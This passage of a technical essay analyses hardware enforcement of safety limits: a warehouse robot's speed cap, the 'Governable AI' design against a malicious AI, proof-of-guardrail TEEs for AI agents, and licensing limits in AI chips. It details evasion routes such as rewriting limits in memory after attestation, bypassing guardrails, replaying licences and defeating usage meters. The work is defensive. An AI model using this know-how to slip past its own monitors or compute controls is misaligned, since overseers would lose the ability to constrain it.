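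They also found a flaw in how the HSM verified signatures on its own firmware, which let them install an altered version with a back door that survived later updates. The manufacturer released fixes. The HSM's case and tamper sensors gave no protection because the attack required no physical access. On the safety team's HSM, such an attacker could sign any rules file without any custodian taking part. The team should therefore connect the HSM only to the computers that need it, whatever certificate it has.

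The ROCA flaw, which researchers led by Matúš Nemec at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published in 2017, was in a program for generating RSA keys. The German chip maker Infineon had supplied it for smart cards, security tokens and TPMs, some of them with FIPS 140-2 certificates. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and the program had a shortcut for finding them. Every prime it produced had the form

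p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a vary from key to key.

A small M shows why this was a mistake. If M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large prime can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210. The powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them, so three quarters of the possible primes can never occur. For 2,048-bit keys, the chips used the product of the first 126 primes as M, which restricted the choice of primes so severely that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that this would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

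The flaw broke the guarantee that nobody can feasibly derive a private key from its public key. Signing and verification worked with the faulty keys, so a functional test would not have revealed the problem. If the safety team had created an RSA root key on such a chip and burned its hash into every gateway, an attacker could have derived the private key with only the public key on a gateway's disk and some rented computers.

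### The case for certification

Certification may still be useful despite these failures, because the public doesn't hear about the flaws that laboratories find before a product goes on sale. In the programme's early years, NIST reported that 80 of the 164 modules that laboratories had tested had security flaws, as did about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. The figures are more than twenty years old, and manufacturers then had less experience with the standard, but the figures still suggest that independent testers find faults that manufacturers miss.

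The programme also saves buyers work. According to the management manual, before it began in 1995 each government office had to assess encryption products by itself, with no common requirements. A warehouse company has even less expertise than those offices did. The published security policy describes a module's roles, algorithms and settings, which the company can compare across manufacturers, whereas an uncertified HSM may come with only a brochure.

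The strongest objection to a rule that permits only certified versions is that certification is slow, so the rule can keep buyers on old code. Hurst notes that the encryption library OpenSSL released a version with ML-DSA in April 2025, but the certificate came about 19 months later, in November 2026. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratories.

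A Level 3 certificate is a sensible minimum for the safety team's shortlist. It is good evidence about the enclosure, the separation of roles and the choice of algorithms, but weaker evidence that the firmware is free of errors.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

Many HSMs on sale still have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST announced that it would place all of these certificates on its historical list after 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the move on that day.

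NIST's active list is consistent with this. In mid-November its oldest entry dated from December 2022, although FIPS 140-2 certificates had been common for two decades before that. *Our Security Certifications*, by the Swiss HSM manufacturer Securosys, lists FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate 4583. The active list contains certificates from 2023 with lower and higher numbers, but not 4583. Securosys' Primus HSM was still waiting for a FIPS 140-3 certificate on 30 November.

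NIST distinguishes historical certificates from revoked ones, which nobody may cite as proof of compliance. A historical certificate has documents that are more than five years old or predate a change in the programme's rules, so they may no longer describe accurately how to use the module. US agencies should not put such modules into new systems, but they may buy them for existing ones and decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. FedRAMP advises cloud providers whose new module is still awaiting validation either to switch to it before it is validated or to keep the historical one, and to record the choice as a risk either way.

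The warehouse company can buy an HSM with a historical certificate, and the change to historical status doesn't make the device any weaker. But the new HSM should last until 2041, so it is worth waiting a few months for an active FIPS 140-3 certificate. If the company sells robots to the US government, it may be required to have an active certificate.

A supplier may say that its module is "in process". The team should find out which of NIST's two lists of modules that have not passed validation it is on. A module on the list of implementations under test is at a laboratory, and NIST has no detailed information about it yet. For a module on the list of modules in process, NIST has at least received a test report.

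### Questions for a supplier

NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and confirms that the validated module provides all the cryptographic services in the product. The safety team should compare the letter with NIST's website and then ask these questions:

- Which parts of the product are inside the boundary? Are the screen, the token reader and the quorum function among them?
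- Which hardware and firmware versions does the certificate list, and which versions will you deliver?
- What is the overall level, and which areas have a different level or do not apply?
- What caveats and excluded components are there, and why?
- Is the signature scheme we plan to use an approved algorithm in this version?
- Does the quorum apply to every signature, and does the HSM identify each custodian separately?
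- Can we load our own program without leaving the approved mode? Who has tested the separation between that program and the keys?
- Has anyone independent tested the module against side-channel attacks, fault injection and malformed commands? May we read the reports?
- When you last repaired a serious flaw, how long did the repair take, and how long did the new certificate take?
- When does the certificate leave the active list, and will you have this model validated again?

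## Making the constraint hold when the host is compromised

Certified hardware and a clean start do not protect the gateway's software while it runs. Suppose the gateway starts at six in the morning. Every signature in the boot chain verifies, the TPM releases the actuator key, and the company's server accepts the gateway's quote. At ten o'clock an intruder gains administrator rights and changes one number in the enforcement program's working memory, raising the speed limit from 1.5 to 3.1 metres per second.

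The enforcement program still compares every command with its limit, but it now approves 3.1 m/s. Suppose for now that the microcontroller on the motor cable checks the code that the gateway attaches to each command, but not the speed. The code is valid, so the robot speeds up. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it now needs 4.8 metres to stop instead of 1.1.

An inspector would find nothing wrong, because the fuses, the TPM index and the signed rules file all still contain 1.5 m/s. A new quote taken at five past ten also matches, because the PCRs hold hashes of what the gateway loaded at six, and no program has sent the TPM another digest since.

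### Load-time and run-time integrity

Load-time integrity means that code and data were correct when the computer loaded them, and run-time integrity means that they stay correct while the program uses them. *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), a survey of run-time defences, classes secure boot, measured boot and Linux's IMA as checks at boot or load time. After these checks, an attacker can still exploit errors in how a program handles memory, without changing any file. In the simplest case the attacker changes the value of one variable, as the intruder did with the speed limit.

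More frequent attestation would not have caught this, because a hash of the program's code does not cover a number in its working memory. Attestation can also miss a change to the code itself, if malware infects the device, runs and restores the original software before the next report. *CASU* (2022), a design for small microcontrollers, addresses this by blocking every change to program memory except an authorised update. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) presents RATA, which instead records the time of the last change in a place that no software can alter. Both designs would suit the robot's microcontroller, but neither protects working memory, which programs have to be able to change.

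Other defences monitor the order in which a program runs its instructions. Control-flow integrity compares the program's jumps with a map of permitted ones and normally stops the program at any other jump. Control-flow attestation sends a signed record of the jumps to a remote verifier. Neither would detect the altered limit. The program takes the same branch to approve a command of 12 under a limit of 15 as it does to approve a command of 25 under a limit of 31, so the two records are identical. Some defences also track data, but Ammar and colleagues note that policies for either kind are hard to write without leaving gaps.

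A program can also report selected values while it runs. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes how to stop a program from tampering with the component that records its measurements. If the robot's enforcement program recorded the limit it used for each command, the next report to the server would include the 31, but the robot would already have driven at 3.1 m/s.

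The planning model has the same weakness, because the gateway hashes the model's weights only when it loads them. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) altered data in a graphics processor's memory after loading, and changing a single bit cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) have since defeated it in *GPUThor*.

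### Five ways a compromised host can defeat a rule

| Failure | Example on the robot | How it would show | Hardware that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check is skipped | A second program on the gateway uses the actuator key to send its own commands | The microcontroller has received commands that the enforcement program never approved | A motor controller that obeys only the component that makes the comparison |
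| The checked value is replaced | The limit in working memory changes from 15 to 31 | The wheels turn too fast although every stored copy of the limit is correct | A comparison inside the chip that holds the limit |
| The inputs are false | The gateway reports an aisle when the robot is in the loading bay | The reported position disagrees with an independent sensor | A sensor wired directly to the component that decides |
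| Old state is replayed | The gateway resends an earlier command or loads last year's rules | A sequence number or version number does not rise | A counter that cannot go back |
| The service is blocked | The gateway discards an order to stop | An expected message does not arrive | A timer that brakes the robot; a stop button wired past the gateway |

The evidence in the third column has to come from outside the gateway, because an intruder who can rewrite the speed limit can also rewrite the gateway's logs. The microcontroller should therefore count the commands it receives, and the wheel sensor should report to the microcontroller.

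An attacker who reads the unsealed actuator key from the gateway's memory can compute a valid code for any command without running the enforcement program.

A valid signature does not guarantee that the signed data is true. If the camera program runs on the gateway, an intruder can make it sign a false position. The company could lay a magnetic strip across the entrance to the loading bay and connect a magnetic sensor to the microcontroller. The intruder would then have to tamper with the floor or the sensor, which nobody can do over the network.

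To prevent replay, the code on each command should also cover a sequence number, and the microcontroller should reject any number not higher than the last. Otherwise an attacker who recorded "forward at 1.4 m/s" in an empty aisle can send it again when someone is standing there. The microcontroller can avoid storing the number permanently by choosing a random value at every start and requiring the gateway to include it in each code. These checks don't help if the attacker has the key, so the host must have no access to it.

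A TPM acts only when software calls it, which makes it hard for a TPM to stop malware from blocking an action. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) calls such components passive. These components can prove that a device performed an action, but malware can discard the request for it. If malware took over many devices, their owner might have to send someone to reprogram each one by hand.

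GAROTA is an active alternative for small microcontrollers. The owner chooses an event, such as a button press, a timer or a network message, and a short trusted routine that must run when it occurs. Added hardware monitors some of the processor's signals and prevents other software from disabling the event or changing the routine. If anything interrupts the routine, the chip resets and runs the routine before any other program. Aliaj and colleagues formally verified the hardware, but the owner is responsible for making sure the routine is correct.

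The warehouse company can get much of this protection with ordinary parts. The emergency stop button should cut power to the motors through its own wire, and the microcontroller should brake if no valid command arrives for, say, 100 milliseconds. If the server's permit expires after ten minutes, a gateway that ignores the server can't keep the robot moving for longer than that. An intruder can still stop the robot by withholding messages, which disrupts deliveries but is much less dangerous than excess speed.

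### Governable AI

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) claim that their design would hold against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst intentions. Their main example is a self-driving car. The AI runs on one computer, and a separate controller connects to the sensors, steering, motors and brakes. The controller contains a TPM and runs Linux with a rule enforcement module, which checks every command from the AI.

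The module's interpreter translates rules written in nearly ordinary language into a formal version, which its engine applies. The rules may not use recursion or probabilities, so the same command in the same state always gets the same result. When a command breaks a rule, the module can either substitute a safe command or send none. For example, if the AI commands too sharp a turn, the module can set the steering to the maximum angle allowed at the current speed.

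Experts write the rules, and an authorised person signs them on an offline computer with a key in a USB device. A second offline computer signs the module itself. The design also allows M-of-N signatures. It rests on three assumptions:

- H1: the AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- H2: the AI attacks only through software and networks. Physical attacks are out of scope.
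- H3: people can write rules that cover the foreseeable risks and that are sufficient if the system enforces them fully.

Wang and colleagues then list nine attack paths and answer each one.

| Attack path | Their answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| P1: the module has errors | A small program, exhaustive tests and formal verification | Verification of the whole engine |
| P2: the rules are flawed or incomplete | Qualified institutions write them | H3 |
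| P3: the AI bypasses the module | The operating system lets only the module use the actuator port | The operating system (P5) |
| P4: the AI alters the module | A signature check before loading | The trusted computing platform (P6) |
| P5: the AI alters the operating system | Boot checks based on the TPM | The system staying sound after start-up |
| P6: the AI alters the trusted computing platform | The platform resists software attacks on itself | H2 and the quality of the platform |
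| P7: the AI alters the signing program | The same boot checks, on offline computers | The trusted computing platform (P6) |
| P8: the AI alters the rules file | A signature check before loading | P4, P7 and P9 |
| P9: the signing key leaks | The key never leaves its chip | H2 |

Physical separation protects the limit better than the robot's gateway does. A planner with a command line on the gateway might be able to change the limit directly, whereas the AI in the car can only send commands to the controller and would need a flaw in the software that receives them to take it over. But Wang and colleagues also assume that their attacker has the full source code and knows every vulnerability. Their argument therefore holds only if the receiving software and the Linux kernel beneath it have no exploitable flaws. Boot checks cannot establish this, because a signed kernel may contain undiscovered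 errors.

Wang and colleagues want a module simple enough to verify completely, but suggest building it from existing rule engines such as Drools or Prolog. Their long use is some evidence of the engines' quality, but Anderson's third condition requires analysis and tests that can be shown to be complete.

### Where the proof stops

Wang and colleagues support their claim with a formal proof. Let m be the program that the controller loads and REM the correct module. The signature check compares the hash of m with the signed hash of REM. If the two hashes are equal, and no two different files have the same hash, then m = REM. The same reasoning shows that the loaded rules r equal the adequate rules q. By H3, applying q to any command c in any state s gives an acceptable command, so m(c, r, s) is always acceptable.

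These equalities hold at the moment of loading. Let m(t) and r(t) be the program and rules in memory at time t, with loading at t = 0. The signature checks establish that m(0) = REM and r(0) = q, but the conclusion requires both equalities to hold whenever a later command arrives, and the proof doesn't show that they do. On the robot, the equality for the rules fails, because r(0) contains 15 and r(t) contains 31.

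The proof also covers only the module's output. No formula represents the actuator port, so the proof does not rule out a command that reaches the motors by another route. It assumes that the state s is correct, but a faulty or spoofed sensor could supply a false one. Under H3, adequate rules exist, but the proof also requires the signers to have signed those rules and not a worse set. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks and the quality of the rules, but they assume that an operating system stays uncompromised after it passes its boot checks. This assumption is the more serious problem because the design is meant to stop software attacks.

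The cryptographic argument is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues list RSA and elliptic-curve signature schemes, which an attacker with a large quantum computer could break without guessing the key. Their calculation that guessing a 256-bit key would take far longer than the Earth will exist does not cover that attack.

The main experiment tested whether the module corrects an AI's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, planned routes across grids with passable and impassable squares. It attempted ten random maps of each size, ten times each.

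| Map size | GPT-4o-mini alone | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When the model tried to leave the road, the module rejected the step and returned an explanation of the violation, and the model retried until a step complied. Blocking bad steps accounts for the perfect compliance, but the model reached its destination because it could retry. Schneider's result implies that a monitor that only blocks steps cannot ensure arrival. The module also had a correct map, and the model did not try to attack the module.

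Another experiment did test tampering. Linux refused to run the module's altered program file and refused to open the altered rules file. IMA made both checks and logged the failures. In a further test, a kernel hook stopped a malicious process from opening the actuator port. Wang and colleagues say it would also stop a process with full administrator privileges.

None of these tests altered the kernel or changed the module's memory after it had started. The intruder who changed 15 to 31 would have passed the file checks, because the files were unaltered. A stronger test would give the attacker control of the controller's kernel and check whether a forbidden command can reach the motors. Wang and colleagues list a formal analysis of everything the module depends on as future work. Their separate controller, signed rules and deterministic checks are good choices for the robot, but the proof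 does not fully support the claim that an AI could not break the design.

### Proof that a check ran

A TEE can protect a checking program from the operating system after start-up and prove to outsiders that the program ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to help people who talk to an AI agent on someone else's server. The developer may advertise a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages and actions, but users cannot tell whether it is switched on.

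In this design, the developer puts a public wrapper program, which includes the guardrail, into a TEE. The TEE hashes the wrapper, and the developer then loads the private agent into the TEE. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper. For each response, the TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the user's message and the response. The user compares the wrapper's hash with one computed from the public code and checks that the other hash matches the conversation. The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent for the user to make these checks.

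Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They simulated a developer who changes a line of the guardrail (10 trials), a byte of the signed document (100 trials) or the response (100 trials). Verification detected every change. The TEE increased response times by about 34% on average. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the whole system has to fit in the TEE's memory.

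One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Its recall on unsafe content was 0.54, meaning it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe messages. An agent that answered one of those could still supply a valid proof. Jin and colleagues say their proof should not be advertised as a proof of safety. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail to find unsafe messages it misclassifies, or load an agent that can run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail from there. The researchers recommend restricting the agent to text that the TEE cannot execute.

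The proof also covers less than its name suggests. In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside service that the wrapper called over the internet. The TEE proved that the wrapper was programmed to send the message there and use the answer, but the user still had to trust the service to run the right model.

A proof of execution is more useful for the robot's speed limit, because comparing two numbers correctly catches every command above 1.5 m/s. But proving each command separately would be too slow, since generating a proof took about 98 milliseconds in the experiment, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels about 15 centimetres in that time. A code made with a shared secret key takes far less time, and the motor controller can check it before the wheels turn. Chatbot users, by contrast, can check a proof only after receiving the response.

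### Moving the decision and the only path to the motors

The remedy is to put both the approval decision and the only path to the motors behind a hardware boundary that the host cannot cross. If the hardware protects only the decision, altered gateway software can submit one command for approval and send the motors another. The ten o'clock failure happened because only the path was protected, so the microcontroller passed on whatever the gateway had approved.

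The robot's microcontroller should therefore read the limit from its own fuses and compare it with both the commanded speed and the speed measured by the wheel sensor. The motor controller should accept only commands that carry a code the microcontroller generates with a key the gateway never holds. An intruder can still set the gateway's copy of the limit to 31, but the microcontroller will discard the resulting command for 3.1 m/s. The sealed actuator key is still useful because it stops unapproved software from submitting commands.

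The boundary could be a TEE on the gateway, a separate microcontroller, or a fixed interlock, which is a circuit or mechanism that prevents a dangerous state without running a program.

| | TEE on the gateway | Separate microcontroller | Fixed interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it can apply | The whole rules file, including zones | Top speed, a command list, counters and timers | One threshold or switch |
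| What it shares with the gateway's software | The processor and memory chips | A data cable and perhaps a power supply | Perhaps a power supply |
| What an intruder on the gateway can still do | Withhold processor time, supply false inputs or look for leaks | Send harmful sequences of permitted commands, or none | Anything that stays below the threshold |
| How the company changes a rule | A signed update | Fuses for a lower limit; physical access for a new program | Tools and perhaps new parts |

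A trusted execution environment (TEE) can apply the most detailed rules and may need no extra chip. *CyFence* (2025) uses a TEE to compare a controller's output with limits from a mathematical model of the machine. In a test on a car's anti-lock brakes, it limited what an attacker could do and added negligible delay. *Airlock* (November 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts an AI agent's policy checker in a separate, hardware-isolated virtual machine.

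A program in a TEE often needs the operating system for networking and files. *Ringmaster* (2026) is a design for controllers, such as a drone's autopilot, that have to use these services and still operate safely if the operating system is compromised. A TEE can also disturb the timing of a real-time operating system on the same processor. According to *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026), a TEE service that runs without interruption can block the regular tick the operating system uses to keep time. If it blocked a one-millisecond tick for 20 milliseconds in every second, the clock would lose about 2%. A ten-second timer would then end 0.2 seconds late, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel another 30 centimetres. The TEE on a leased robot may also be open to physical attacks, which the next section covers.

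The microcontroller has its own clock and memory, and its program can be short enough to analyse completely. Its weak point is how the company updates it. If the gateway can install new programs on it, an intruder on the gateway may be able to as well, unless the microcontroller itself verifies each program's signature. Disconnecting the programming wires from the gateway is safer, but a technician then has to visit each robot to update it.

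An interlock has no software to attack. A simple circuit could count pulses from a wheel sensor and cut the motor power above a fixed rate. The magnetic sensor at the loading bay could open a switch in the circuit that lets the motors reverse, which would enforce the bay rule without relying on the position the gateway reports. But such a circuit cannot distinguish a legitimate exception from a violation, and a sudden loss of power may leave a loaded robot in a bad place.

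For this robot, the microcontroller should enforce the top speed, and an interlock set slightly higher, perhaps at 1.8 m/s, should catch its failures. The detailed zone rules are too complicated for the microcontroller or the interlock, but they can run in a TEE if the gateway's processor has one. The company can test the whole design by giving an engineer full control of a spare gateway, including its memory, and measuring the wheel speed. If the robot exceeds 1.5 m/s, part of the decision or the path is still on the host, though staying below that speed does not prove the design is sound.

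### A key switch left in the wrong position

Chemical plants have long used separate safety controllers. When temperature or pressure becomes dangerous, the safety controller shuts the process down, whatever the ordinary control system is doing. In 2017 attackers installed malware, known as TRITON or TRISIS, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers were Triconex models made by Schneider Electric.

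Each controller had a physical key switch and did not accept changes to its program when the switch was set to "run". According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, the switch was set to "program" while the plant was operating. Dragos first reported that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the product. Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reports that Schneider Electric later found the attackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw, but said the attack still needed the switch to be set to "program".

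The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved from the plant's office network through its control network to the safety system, where they altered the controllers' firmware in memory. The malware had bugs, and several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation of that shutdown uncovered the attack. With better-written malware, the attackers might still have controlled the safety system when the plant needed it.

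Triconex controllers also have three processors that run the same logic and vote on each output. This guards against a random fault in one processor, but not against an attacker who loads the same altered logic into all three. Dragos notes that many plants connect their safety controllers to the ordinary control network to save wiring and make data easier to collect. That connection also gives an intruder a route to those controllers. An attacker can cause a shutdown fairly easily, but needs detailed knowledge of the plant to cause physical damage.

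The FBI advises plants to control who changes the switch position, audit the keys and display an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises removing the key and storing it securely. These measures depend on people continuing to follow them, and an engineer who often changes the program has a reason to leave the key in place.

If the robot's microcontroller has a programming switch, the designers should make the same switch disconnect the motors, so that nobody can drive the robot while its program can be changed. If a technician forgets to turn the switch back, the robot won't move, and the shift manager will soon notice. A chemical plant can't easily do the same, because its safety controller has to keep working for as long as the process runs.

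## Fixing limits in AI chips whose owner may attack them

The chemical plant's owner wanted the safety controllers to work, and the warehouse company wants its robots to stay below 1.5 m/s. Suppose the warehouse company also trains its planning model in its own data centre, and a regulator limits how much computation it may use. The limit would have to hold in the company's AI accelerators, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The company guards the building that houses them and gains if the limit fails.

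An owner can cut a chip's power at any moment, control every message it receives and buy spare chips to practise on. The warehouse's server can withhold jobs from a suspicious gateway, but the regulator can't withhold them from a suspicious chip, because the owner supplies them. The regulator's main advantage is that training a large model takes thousands of chips. If bypassing the limit takes one day per chip, a technician would need more than 40 working years to do it on 10,000 chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, therefore gives priority to attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips.

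### What AI chips already contain

Many of the parts needed already exist. Petrie cites Nvidia's documentation for the H100, a widely used accelerator, which describes secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the chip also holds keys that Nvidia fuses into it during manufacture, produces signed attestation reports, and has counters for arithmetic, memory access and data traffic.

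Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, extends this protection to groups of chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode that encrypts the links between accelerators and the links from them to the main processor. The accelerator releases its session keys only after the attestation reports pass their checks.

Outsiders can't easily inspect most of this circuitry. OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust, could help because anyone can study them. Caliptra is a block that chip makers can build into data-centre processors. Auditors would still have to take some chips apart to check that they match the open design.

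O'Gara and colleagues list the components that a limit on the owner would also need. The table combines their list with the existing features.

| Function | What accelerators have now | What a limit on the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Secure boot and rollback protection | Resistance to fault injection |
| Identity | A device key | A key that even the owner can't extract |
| Memory | A little protected space for the lowest permitted firmware version | Space for licence numbers and usage totals that survive a power cut |
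| Usage | Performance counters that users can reset | Meters that only a valid new licence can refill |
| Enclosure | Little protection against skilled physical attack | Tamper sensors that work beside a very hot chip |

A usage meter changes too fast for the chip to save every new value, because flash memory is slow and wears out. If the chip saves its total once an hour, an owner who cuts the power just before each save gets almost an hour of uncounted computation every time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save, or rounding the total up at every start. Adding an hour at each start would affect an honest owner little and remove the benefit of cutting the power.

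### Offline licensing, step by step

Offline licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it has a current licence from a regulator. It is "offline" because the chip can check the licence without a network connection. Petrie's version needs only a firmware update on chips that already have secure boot, rollback protection and some protected memory:

1. The chip has a unique identity, which the owner can read but not change. Its signed firmware contains the regulator's public key.
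2. The owner sends the identity to the regulator and asks for a licence. Email is enough, so the chip can stay disconnected.
3. The regulator signs a small file with the chip's identity, a licence number and a budget.
4. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the number, and rejects absurd budgets such as negative ones.
5. The chip records the licence number in protected memory and then adds the budget to its meter. If it added the budget first, the owner could cut the power before the chip recorded the number, and then use the licence again.
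6. The meter counts down as the chip works.
7. At zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it finds none, it stops.

A licence for 10^21 operations lasts 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. If the chip is busy only 40% of the time, the licence lasts about 29 days. Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, because they are easier to measure and they closely track running time. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

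The same scheme could limit the leased robots by metres driven instead of operations. Chandra and colleagues would use a signed licence to release the computing power that voters in their system approve for an AI agent.

### Why the licence number must rise

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip reject any licence number lower than the last one it used. Under this rule, the chip would still accept its most recent licence again, because that number is equal to the last one. Petrie's rule prevents this by accepting only a number higher than any used before.

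| Licence offered | Highest number used so far | "Reject if lower" | "Accept only if higher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, for the first time | 6 | Accept | Accept |
| 7, again | 7 | Accept | Reject |
| 6, again | 7 | Reject | Reject |

Under the weaker rule, the owner could load licence 7 every 11.6 days forever. As with the robot's rules counter, an attacker who has stolen the regulator's key could raise the licence number so high that the chip rejects every later licence. The designers can prevent this by limiting how much the number may increase at once, say to ten above the last.

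The chip has to store the highest used number in memory that the owner can't return to an earlier state. The owner can restore an earlier state of ordinary flash memory even if the chip signs the record. Petrie suggests counting licences in unused fuses, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds. If each licence burns one fuse, three years of continuous work at 11.6 days per licence takes 95 fuses. In Petrie's simplest design, a chip also loses the rest of its budget when it loses power, so a chip that restarts every week would burn 156 fuses in three years.

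A chip without suitable memory can instead send the regulator a new random number to sign each time it starts, like the nonce in a TPM quote. The chip then needs approval after every restart, so a delay at the regulator can leave it idle.

### Stockpiles, meters and throttles

Owners can also stockpile licences. Twenty unused ones would keep a chip running for about 231 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Before signing more, the regulator can require an attestation report showing that the chip has used the earlier ones. An expiry date would also work, but only if the chip has a clock that the owner can't set back.

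An owner may be able to attack the meter by physically altering the signals it counts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest measuring several quantities, such as arithmetic, memory traffic and energy. A chip that reports heavy memory traffic but almost no arithmetic would then look suspicious. Petrie adds that a mismatch must carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining budget, or the owner can keep trying.

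Slowing an unlicensed chip is less disruptive than stopping it. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, to cut such a chip to 1% of its normal performance. Its owner could still retrieve data and run small jobs. But 100,000 of these chips would together have the arithmetic capacity of 1,000 licensed ones, so the regulator may also need to restrict the connections between them.

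*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* makes the stopping mechanism harder to remove by using many small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ansari estimates that a block needs at most about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The design needs new chips, whereas Petrie's firmware could run on existing ones.

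### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence limits how much a chip computes, but not what it computes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a way to apply more detailed rules. A second, smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and the outside world. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors.

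The guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the accelerator. It can sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train" without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules, such as blocking a training run above a threshold unless the developer has added certain safety features. Like the microcontroller on the robot's motor cable, it has to control the only path into and out of the hardware it limits.

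The choice of path affects the cost. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so protecting a link that carries 900 billion bytes a second would need

900 × 10^9 × 75 / (2 × 10^15) ≈ 3%

of that capacity. The figure is about 11% for the traffic between the chip and its main memory, but only 0.5% for the slower connection to the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne favour a modified network card as a guarantee processor, partly because other companies could make it and add it to existing servers. The card sees less of what happens inside each accelerator.

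A group of approved parties, which could range from the chip's owner to a quorum of governments, can update the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might block its accelerator unless it receives regular updates, for example every three months. This prevents an owner from keeping an old ruleset indefinitely, but it also lets whoever signs the updates stop every chip by not signing. Some updates could change the rules for approving later ones, so a quorum that approves one bad update may lose the power to reverse it.

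### An enclosure around a very hot chip

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past use. For limits on future use, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the accelerator before an attacker can reach the guarantee processor. If the enclosure only erased the secret keys, the chip could still train models without them.

The enclosure could contain a fine mesh of wires whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts or drills it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the external power is off. A capacitor could destroy the chip by sending a damaging voltage through it, or the chip could destroy itself by burning thousands of antifuses that have to stay unburned for it to work. Petrie and Aarne also discuss nanothermite, a reactive powder that would melt parts of the chip.

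Security modules certified at FIPS Level 4 already have enclosures that detect penetration, but the modules produce far less heat than an accelerator, which may give off 1,200 watts. A barrier between the accelerator chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A barrier around both needs openings for air or coolant, and an attacker might get in through any of them. Technicians also have to open ordinary servers to replace faulty parts, whereas a secure enclosure should ideally never be opened.

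Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but concede that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown. Changes to the accelerator itself would also spread slowly. They estimate that designers need one to four years to add them and that older chips take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become uncompetitive, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

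Even in a perfect enclosure, a guarantee processor cannot determine whether someone searching a program for security flaws intends to repair or exploit them. It also cannot govern chips that lack such a processor, so a country with its own chip factories could leave an agreement by making ordinary accelerators.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed the literature and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering but no fundamental research), requires research and development (plausible but has no working prototypes), and speculative.

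| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| TEEs that attest to an accelerator's workload | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation through cryptographic licences | Near-term on existing commercial TEEs; requires R&D to resist determined attackers |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
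| Compute licensing | Currently deployable for reports to a regulator; requires R&D for enforcement in hardware |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

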